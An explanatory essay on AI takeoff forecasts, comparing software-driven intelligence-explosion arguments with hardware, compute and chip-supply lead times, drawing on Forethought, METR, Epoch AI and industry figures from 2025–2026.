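# Slow hardware and fast software in AI takeoff forecasts

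## The disagreement about software speed and hardware speed

In AI forecasting, a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world accelerate sharply. Forecasters disagree by decades about how long a takeoff would last, and much of the disagreement comes from a difference between software and physical things. A company can copy an AI system onto another computer in seconds, but it waits months or years for a new chip, robot, factory or power plant. Economists call these capital goods because people use them to produce other things. A capital good's lead time is the delay between ordering it or starting to build it and having it in productive use.

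Lead times matter to two questions that people often confuse. One is whether scarce hardware limits how capable AI becomes. Developers need compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, to train models, run them and test research ideas, so a chip shortage could hold back research. The other is whether scarce hardware limits how fast capable AI changes the physical economy of mines, factories, building sites and power grids. A forecaster can think that scarce hardware will slow these economic changes without limiting capability. Such a forecaster expects AI far beyond human ability to appear in existing data centres while the world outside them looks much as it did the year before.

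Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics, but thinks their best arguments show at most that the changes will be slower, more uneven and smaller than enthusiasts expect, not that the direction of change will be different. If Williams is right, most of the serious disagreement is about delays.

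### Three ways for AI to improve AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion. He did not specify which part of the machine would improve. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, each with its own delay.

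In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data that developers use to train AI, as well as the methods for getting more out of a finished model. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Smaller changes to an existing model take much less time. If this loop could keep AI progress accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

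In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Better designs yield more computing power from the same number of factories. But manufacturers need many months to fit the new technology into their plants and print enough chips to matter. The delay varies widely. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design immediately, but an advance at ASML has no effect until the improved machine is built and installed.

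In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the chip factories. The additional chips support more and better AI, which designs better robots. Each loop has a longer delay than the one before because it adds a physical step. New software runs on chips that are already installed, a new chip design has to go through a factory, and greater production requires a new factory, which takes years to build.

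Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect developers to automate software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate training data by observing their own staff. Chip research relies on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists at other companies pass from master to apprentice. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI. Even if AI took over software research and chip research on the same day, software could go through several rounds of improvement before the first better chips arrived.

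A loop with a short delay is not necessarily strong. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on returns, usually expressed in terms of doubling time. For continuous growth, doubling time equals 0.69 divided by the growth rate, so an economy growing at 3% a year doubles in 23 years and one growing at 30% doubles in 2.3 years. Progress accelerates if doubling a loop's inputs more than doubles its output, because each doubling then arrives sooner than the last. If output less than doubles, the initial burst from automation fades.

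Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think the slowest loop, chip production, is the most likely to sustain acceleration by itself. They give it about an 80% chance, compared with about 65% for chip technology and 50% for software. With all three running together, the figure is about 90%. Chip production scores high because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in robot design pushes the return above that. Research has no such guarantee, since later discoveries may be harder to make than earlier ones. Davidson and his coauthors call these estimates very rough. The estimates also leave out regulation and conflict, which could matter most for chip production because it needs land, mines and building permits.

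The loops can therefore combine in quite different ways, and Forethought describes three courses of events that its authors find fairly plausible:

- In a gradual scenario, software and chip design are too weak to sustain acceleration. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only as automated industry makes more chips, though it eventually becomes extremely fast.
- In a bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows, and a long wait for hardware follows.
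- In a rapid scenario, software improves by a factor of a million or more within months. The resulting AI then finds ways to cut the lead times for chips and factories, so that the physical loops are already fast when they begin.

In the rapid scenario, factory lead times depend partly on how far software gets first, so the question about the economy depends partly on the question about capability. The scenario also assumes that better technology can greatly shorten those lead times. That is a claim about construction and manufacturing, and facts about software cannot establish it.

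Which loop dominates would also affect who holds power. Most AI chips are in the United States, so a software explosion would probably happen there, and one company might get far ahead of the others. An explosion that needed chip factories, mines and power plants would involve many more countries, and Forethought expects it to favour places that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman discuss why a software explosion would be faster and harder to govern.

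### The main positions

Some forecasters expect AI software to improve very quickly and industry to follow within years. The best-known such forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Scott Alexander, who worked on it, describes its reasoning and the case against it in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten.

The sceptics in Alexander's account think that compute and similar constraints limit AI progress, while factory construction times and regulation limit automation. If they are right, AI gets a little more intelligent, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the extra chips to get more intelligent again. AI and industry advance together, and the takeoff lasts decades.

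*AI 2027* rejects the claim that compute is a bottleneck. Alexander attributes about half of the growth in AI capability since 2020 to better algorithms and the rest to additional compute. If automated researchers improved algorithms ten times as fast while the stock of chips stayed the same, AI as a whole would improve about five times as fast, because the half of progress that comes from algorithms would speed up tenfold and the other half would stop. Sceptics reply that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute, so ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips might achieve far less than ten times as much.

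How much a shortage of one input limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily another input can replace it. Suppose a laboratory's output depends equally on researchers and chips. If the elasticity is one, having ten times as many researchers on the same chips multiplies output by about 3.2, and adding more researchers can keep raising output without limit. If the elasticity is one half, the same increase multiplies output by only about 1.8, and no number of researchers could more than double it. At any elasticity below one, the scarcer input sets a ceiling on output. The elasticity also matters for whole economies, where the scarce input might be machines or human labour.

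Alexander grants that the sceptics' reply has some force. The defence of *AI 2027* is that intelligence can still help in many small ways with fixed compute, for example by letting the same researchers think faster. The scenario's team also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants and no extra compute, and most said somewhat faster. The team then compounded these gains and forecast a takeoff to superintelligence lasting about a year. The survey answers are weak support for so short a takeoff, which depends mostly on the compounding. Davidson also finds the compute objection unconvincing in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), though he presents that conclusion as a rough research note.

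If the reply is right, superintelligent systems will arrive before the economy has had time to change, and the question about factories is separate. In *AI 2027*, these systems convert much of industry in about a year, which Alexander says he doubts even though he worked on the scenario. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, takes a similar view of the software stage. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects automated AI research to make as much progress in a single year as was made between the language models GPT-3 and GPT-6.

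Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI, believes that both bottlenecks limit progress. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* ("Superintelligence runs up against the physical world", 2026), he recalls that the supply of chips and networking, not the number of engineers, held back OpenAI's research in 2024. He estimates that researchers now get about 35% of the discoveries they could from their chips. Full automation might raise that to 90%, a large gain that nobody could repeat. Hardware would then limit progress again, and expanding hardware production itself requires hardware, just as a factory that makes bulldozers needs bulldozers to clear its site. McGrew now runs an industrial start-up, so he has a stake in the importance of manufacturing, but he also directed the kind of research at issue. His argument assumes a fixed limit on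 what a chip can do. If better algorithms keep raising that limit, gains from software could continue after researchers reach his 90% mark.

Others expect growth to stay moderate even when AI is very capable, because adoption will be slow and some tasks will be hard to improve. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. A related argument is that weak links, tasks that improve slowly, hold back total output even when all other tasks improve quickly. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, discussed a similar idea in a 2025 podcast. Erdil said that mathematics may be necessary for scientific progress, but that progress has perhaps hundreds of other bottlenecks, so automating mathematics would not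 by itself produce a flood of new technology. Erdil's median estimate of the time until growth exceeds 5% a year for a couple of years was about 35 years, and Barnett's was 10 to 15 years. Barnett added that even if AI were as good as humans at everything and cheap to run, he would be only 70 to 80% sure of growth above 30% a year.

Forecasters with long timelines can still expect explosive economic growth. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize to automate work, told Patel in 2025 that they expected broad automation to bring such growth eventually, but considered the idea of an intelligence explosion misleading. Besiroglu compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, when simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance mattered as well as engines. They also thought that hardware would first delay sufficiently capable AI. Besiroglu said that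 over the previous decade AI had gained roughly one major ability for every thousandfold increase in training compute, and that perhaps three or four more tenfold increases remained before data centres, power supplies and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

Patel brought two of these positions together in a discussion between Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that they disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, with Kokotajlo putting it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave a slightly lower estimate of 10 to 20% over the next three years.

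Erdil said the main difference between them was belief in the software-only loop. As he described it, successive AI systems use a fixed pool of compute, and a roughly fixed amount of data not generated by AI, more and more efficiently for AI research. For the explosion to happen, the loop has to continue through many factors of ten before it fizzles out, perhaps delivering ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence for this was too weak to justify high confidence, though he did not claim it was impossible. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expected progress to accelerate afterwards, probably by a lot. He thought AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would then disappear fairly quickly.

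The evidence available that month was consistent with both readings. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith 2026) reports a finding by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that each unit of AI progress has cost more in research spending than the last. It also quotes a guess by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in progress at the AI company Anthropic. Both can be true, because AI can speed up research considerably but not enough for the speed-up to sustain itself.

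Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. He has moved his dates earlier several times. In 2023 he expected AI that could do any remote job in about 40 years; in 2025 he told Barnett 30 years, and told Patel around 2045. Barnett asked whether someone who keeps revising in one direction should move the whole way to the shorter forecast. Erdil answered that he had not revised often enough to show a bias. He now predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Besiroglu told Patel in 2025 that seeing an AI finish an unfamiliar Steam game would substantially change his own forecast.

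## Whether AI can keep improving on the chips that exist

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how far the software loop could run before it stalls. Much depends on how AI research uses chips. AI systems that do the work of researchers run on chips while they read, plan and write code. Researchers, whether people or machines, also need chips to test ideas, usually by training a model with a proposed change and comparing it with one without the change.

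Better algorithms directly reduce the computation that an AI researcher needs to think. If a company halves that computation, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and this feedback drives a software intelligence explosion. The effect on experiments is less clear. When training takes less computation, the company can run more experiments on models of a given ability, but it may learn little from small experiments about how to build the next, much larger model.

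### How fixed chips could cap research

Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The usual choice for AI research is

F = [aK^r + (1−a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here F is research effort, K is compute for experiments, and L is research labour, including AI systems that replace people. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures the importance of compute. The exponent r determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−r). When r is negative, the elasticity is below one.

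Suppose K and L both start at 1, so F is also 1, and then labour grows while compute stays the same. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as L grows, and F approaches a^(1/r). No amount of labour can raise research effort above that multiple of its starting level. With a = 0.5, the ceiling is 2 when r is −1, 4 when r is −0.5, and 32 when r is −0.2.

| r | Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
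|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

With ten times the labour, the rows are fairly close together, so a modest speed-up today would be weak evidence of the ceiling's height. The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight a. At r = −0.2, raising a from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 6, and reducing it to 0.3 raises the ceiling to about 410. Most of the debate is about r, with a set at one half.

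### Estimates from four laboratories

The first attempt to measure this elasticity in AI research came from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They write the improvement of algorithms as

dA/dt = θA^φF^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If φ is above 1, each proportional improvement makes the next one easier to find. If it is below 1, each makes the next one harder.

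With fixed compute and an elasticity below one, F has a ceiling, so growth can become explosive only if φ is above 1. But in that case a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. With an elasticity above one, φ + λ only has to exceed 1, and they think earlier research leaves this open. At exactly one, φ + (1−a)λ has to exceed 1.

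Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how laboratories responded to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the most research for its money uses more compute per employee, and the increase is larger if compute is a good substitute for staff. The elasticity is the percentage change in compute per employee for each 1% change in wages relative to the price of compute. They had 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

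When they measured compute as processing capacity, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers easy to substitute. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead divided research compute by training compute, to measure how many experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

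The estimates diverge because compute became cheaper relative to wages by one measure and more expensive by another. The price of processing capacity fell sharply relative to wages, and laboratories bought so much of it that wages fell as a share of their research costs, as one would expect if compute were replacing labour. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment, meaning one close to that size, rose faster than wages. By that measure, laboratories were spending more of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

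The data are too limited to show which of these accounts is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. Their method therefore assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments is constant, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. Because research compute is always a third of training compute in these data, relative prices can explain only changes in headcount once training compute is controlled for. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

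Even the higher estimate is fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They call the result qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below one implies a ceiling. With a = 0.5, that ceiling would be above 300, and the margin of error includes an elasticity of one. The study does identify the need to measure how well small experiments can stand in for large ones.

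### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Without good data on AI research, sceptics have borrowed estimates from the rest of the economy. These put r between about −1.2 and −0.15, which at a = 0.5 means a ceiling between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI used an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to r = −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Davidson argues in his note for Forethought that the bottleneck is weaker than such figures imply, and that r for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

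Davidson makes a good case against relying on the manufacturing figures. In studies of this kind, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, whereas a software explosion would multiply research labour by many factors of ten. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a laboratory's best employee instead of its median one. If they are right, better researchers alone could speed up progress slightly more than the manufacturing estimate allows for any amount of labour. But there is equal reason to distrust his preferred range, which also has to be extrapolated a long way.

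Davidson also points out that estimates over longer periods show weaker bottlenecks. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that companies cannot at first make good use of a sudden supply of workers, but later invent production methods that suit it. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. This is less convincing, because a new way of doing research also has to be tried out, and faster thinking does not shorten an experiment. As an extreme example of replacing experiments with thought, he imagines AI systems reasoning through a neural network's calculations instead of running it. He grants that this is infeasible. It would probably use more compute than it saved, because those AI systems would also run on chips.

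A stronger argument is that the scarce input is experiments, not chips. Algorithms that are twice as efficient allow twice as many experiments at the same level of ability, so research labour and experiments both grow during a software explosion. Sceptics can reply that only near-frontier experiments count and that their number stays fixed. Davidson answers that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, since more hiring could not then have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against a mild bottleneck, because laboratories were hiring rapidly at the time. The fall also conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed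 constant.

Small experiments can also mislead, because some algorithms help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to describe a model design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and 4-fold in one that uses 100,000 times the compute. If a company discovers the design and then scales up, some of the gain it credits to algorithms comes from having more compute, and that part would not occur with fixed chips.

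Davidson accepts that this makes an explosion less likely but expects the effect to be small. He thinks companies probably measure progress every few months, so compute has little time to grow between measurements. In another invented example, a company's algorithms appear to become about 3.3 times as efficient in a year, but only 2.5 times as efficient if the company tests the new algorithms with the previous year's compute. Nobody outside the companies can check how large the difference is, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the data.

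Davidson prefers an r above −0.2 mainly because of how high he thinks the ceiling on the speed of progress is. He imagines trillions of extremely capable AI researchers designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising every part of the software. He finds it implausible that they could not speed progress up more than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they could not manage thirtyfold. This expresses a judgement about r in different units, so it is not independent evidence for it. McGrew expects much less from automation, a rise from 35% to 90% of possible discoveries, which is a gain of only about 2.6-fold. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed.

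Davidson's last argument is that developers need only one route to better AI that avoids compute-heavy experiments. They might improve the training data, for instance, or the software that lets a model use tools. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. But they used at most 10^19 operations per model, a scale at which designs that help only in large runs would look weak. Improving data also takes compute, since developers test datasets by training on them.

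Davidson is more cautious than his list of objections might suggest, giving a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips. He expects the value of r within his range to make little difference at first and a large one later. With a thousand times the labour, research effort rises about 10-fold at r = −0.2 and 32-fold at r = 0, already a threefold gap. With 100,000 times the labour, the increases are about 20-fold and 316-fold.

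### How much progress could fit into a year

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate what happens after a company fully automates AI research. They estimate about a 60% chance that better software alone would then produce more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. They measure these years at the recent pace of progress from compute and software together. They attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

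In their scenario, the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Its compute stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity at exactly one, so scarce compute makes extra labour less productive but never imposes a ceiling. They also assume that the company never pauses to understand what its systems are doing, make them safe or assess legal risks. They then run the simulation many times with different values for four uncertain quantities:

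- The initial speed-up in software progress is between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold.
- The returns to software research are between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if it is above one.
- The benefit of extra parallel labour is between 0.15 and 0.6, with a median of 0.3. At the median, doubling the number of researchers speeds progress up by about 23%.
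- Software can improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits.

The evidence for these ranges is mostly indirect. Davidson and Houlden start their estimate of the returns at 1.4, a figure from computer vision. They raise it to 4 because better software also makes AI more capable and because developers keep improving models after the main training. They then lower it in stages to 1.2 to allow for fixed compute and for research getting harder. Several of these adjustments are judgements, and slightly more pessimistic ones would put the median below one. The range for the limits of software is even more speculative. It starts from a comparison between AI training and the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime of learning.

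The initial speed-up affects the headline results most. In the model, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/R−1)) times as long as the one before, where R is the returns and p is the benefit of parallel labour. At the median values, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, so progress accelerates slowly. If software progress jumped to its new pace and stayed there for a year, fitting three years of overall progress into that year would require a sixfold speed-up, and fitting in ten years would require a twentyfold one. About 60% of Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up is above sixfold, and about 17% is above twentyfold. Their full simulations give almost the same results, 57% and 18%.

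How they chose the 2-fold to 32-fold range therefore matters a great deal. They drew on a survey of five researchers, whose direct estimates imply a tenfold speed-up in software progress, and on their own formula, which gives 15-fold. They settled on a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would have found some of the easy improvements before full automation.

A compute ceiling would reduce these numbers. Replacing the elasticity of one with r = −0.2 lowers the formula's speed-up from 15-fold to about 7.5-fold, close to the median Davidson and Houlden adopted. With r = −0.4, the ceiling on software progress is about 5.7-fold, just too low for three years of progress in one year. The 60% estimate could therefore still hold under a mild compute bottleneck, but not under one as severe as in manufacturing. Davidson and Houlden call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have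 little confidence in the specific numbers.

### Efficiency and capability

Davidson and Houlden's analysis begins after AI has automated all research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether progress could become self-sustaining while people still do some of the work. Many earlier models treat enough copies of a weak AI system as equivalent to a stronger one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students could match an outstanding AI researcher.

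He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people increasingly hold research back. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. A software explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

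Tadepalli tests the efficiency condition by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. The result has to exceed one. His central estimates, in continuous growth rates, are 0.92 a year for efficiency and 0.86 a year for research inputs, which gives 1.07, barely enough to pass. Three of his four sources for efficiency measure training, where growing compute might inflate the apparent gains in the way Davidson describes. If efficiency growth were only 7% lower than he estimates, the condition would fail.

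Measuring capability is harder because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this trend with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests and calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to additional compute. This gives a capability figure of 3.45, well above one. The figure depends on METR's 96 test tasks resembling AI research as a whole, including projects much longer than AI can yet complete.

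When Tadepalli varies all his inputs across plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, only the efficiency condition fails. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The simulations are mainly useful for showing which measurement would help most. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

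But Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments. Its compute includes only the chips that run AI researchers, and he says it cannot show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent an explosion. Even if both of his conditions hold, the ceiling that worries Whitfill and Wu could still apply.

### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

By late 2026, AI companies were producing some direct evidence, though none of it came from a laboratory with fixed compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

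The estimate is quite uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give speed-ups from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, and including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4-fold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Some readers drew dramatic conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, believes that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, which requires AI to have plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns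 that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.)

Compute may have contributed more than these readings suggest. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but training compute is separate from the compute that researchers use for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so if both inputs grow by the same proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the extra research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Under the same formula, doubling the pace with fixed compute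 would take about 3.5 times as much research labour.

A large speedup in one part of AI research can also produce only a small speedup overall. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work 1.6 times as fast but total AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and algorithms are one source of progress.

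Progress can also speed up without AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on a broad index of benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to the same models. A new training method can therefore produce a burst of progress as large as the one METR found at Anthropic.

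By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. It found that AI was automating some components while people remained involved. The following month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. AI could have helped with particular improvements without changing the overall pace, or the situation could have changed between the two statements. An executive's remark is much weaker evidence than a formal assessment, although Google carried out that assessment itself.

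Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, often far fewer, and that people tend to overestimate the figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company with modest final training runs can still use many chips to decide what to train. Smaller final runs also mean that near-frontier experiments need less compute, so Anthropic may be able to run more of them than Davidson's history of ever-larger runs would suggest.

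*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published two weeks earlier, did the same for OpenAI. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and considers whether limits on loss could help. Loss falls over time at both companies, but the trend does not show how much of the decline came from better algorithms and how much from additional compute. To estimate the returns to software research, outsiders would need the comparison Davidson requested, between models trained with old and new algorithms on the same amount of compute.

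## How fast chip production can grow

Manufacturers keep adding to the stock of chips available to AI companies. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts growth in the total computing capacity of leading AI chips at about 2.3-fold a year. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, projects that the factories that make advanced chips will expand by only about 14% a year. Forecasts of hardware growth depend largely on how long computing capacity can keep growing so much faster than the factories.

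### From design to data centre

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the leading AI chips and pay other companies to make them. The design determines how much of each scarce component a chip needs, so a design change can cause a shortage for the manufacturers. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, about twice as much as its earlier H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

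TSMC makes the logic chips, which do the calculations, by building up circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* credits TSMC with about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. It also estimates that chip factories, known as fabs, produced 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers on 3 to 5 nanometre processes in the year that supplied the AI chips of 2025. (The nanometre labels name generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) TSMC fabricates the logic about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, but adding capacity takes much longer. In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI allows about two years to upgrade an existing fab with new equipment, and four to five years to build a leading-edge fab from scratch, including permits.

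To print the finest circuits, fabs need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes and which can cost $300 million each. In its July results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard EUV model at around 65 machines in 2026. It planned to increase capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was considering another 30% for 2028, to about 110. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that an earlier plan for 60 machines in 2026 was 25% more than in 2025, so ASML must have shipped about 48 in 2025. A new machine arrives 12 to 18 months after the order.

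Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to the logic chip and supply it with data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of this memory, and the four American designers bought nearly all of it in the second half of 2025. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that it uses roughly three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary computer memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares* shows that memory accounted for 63% of the designers' spending on chip components by the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

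About eight weeks before a chip ships, TSMC mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This step, called advanced packaging, was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites the research firm TrendForce's estimate that capacity will reach 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, roughly nine times the 2023 level.

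Finally, the chips need a building with power and cooling. A large data centre usually takes one to two years to build, and the very largest take two to three, though getting an electricity supply can add to that. The AI company xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days.

### The shortages of late 2026

Memory is the tightest bottleneck. In May, Epoch AI reported that all three suppliers had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Major customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the ASML machines to equip them. Packaging capacity is still short, but less so than before. According to TechSoda, TrendForce expects the gap between demand and TSMC's packaging capacity to shrink from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% at the end of the year.

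Advanced logic capacity is almost as scarce as memory. In 2024 and 2025 AI companies could get more of it by outbidding phone makers, but the newest AI chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin, are moving to TSMC's 3 nanometre lines, which have less spare capacity. In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described that capacity as fiercely contested. SemiAnalysis, another chip research firm, calculates that moving a quarter of the 3 nanometre wafers now used for smartphones to AI would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips, but Nvidia would still have to find scarce memory for them.

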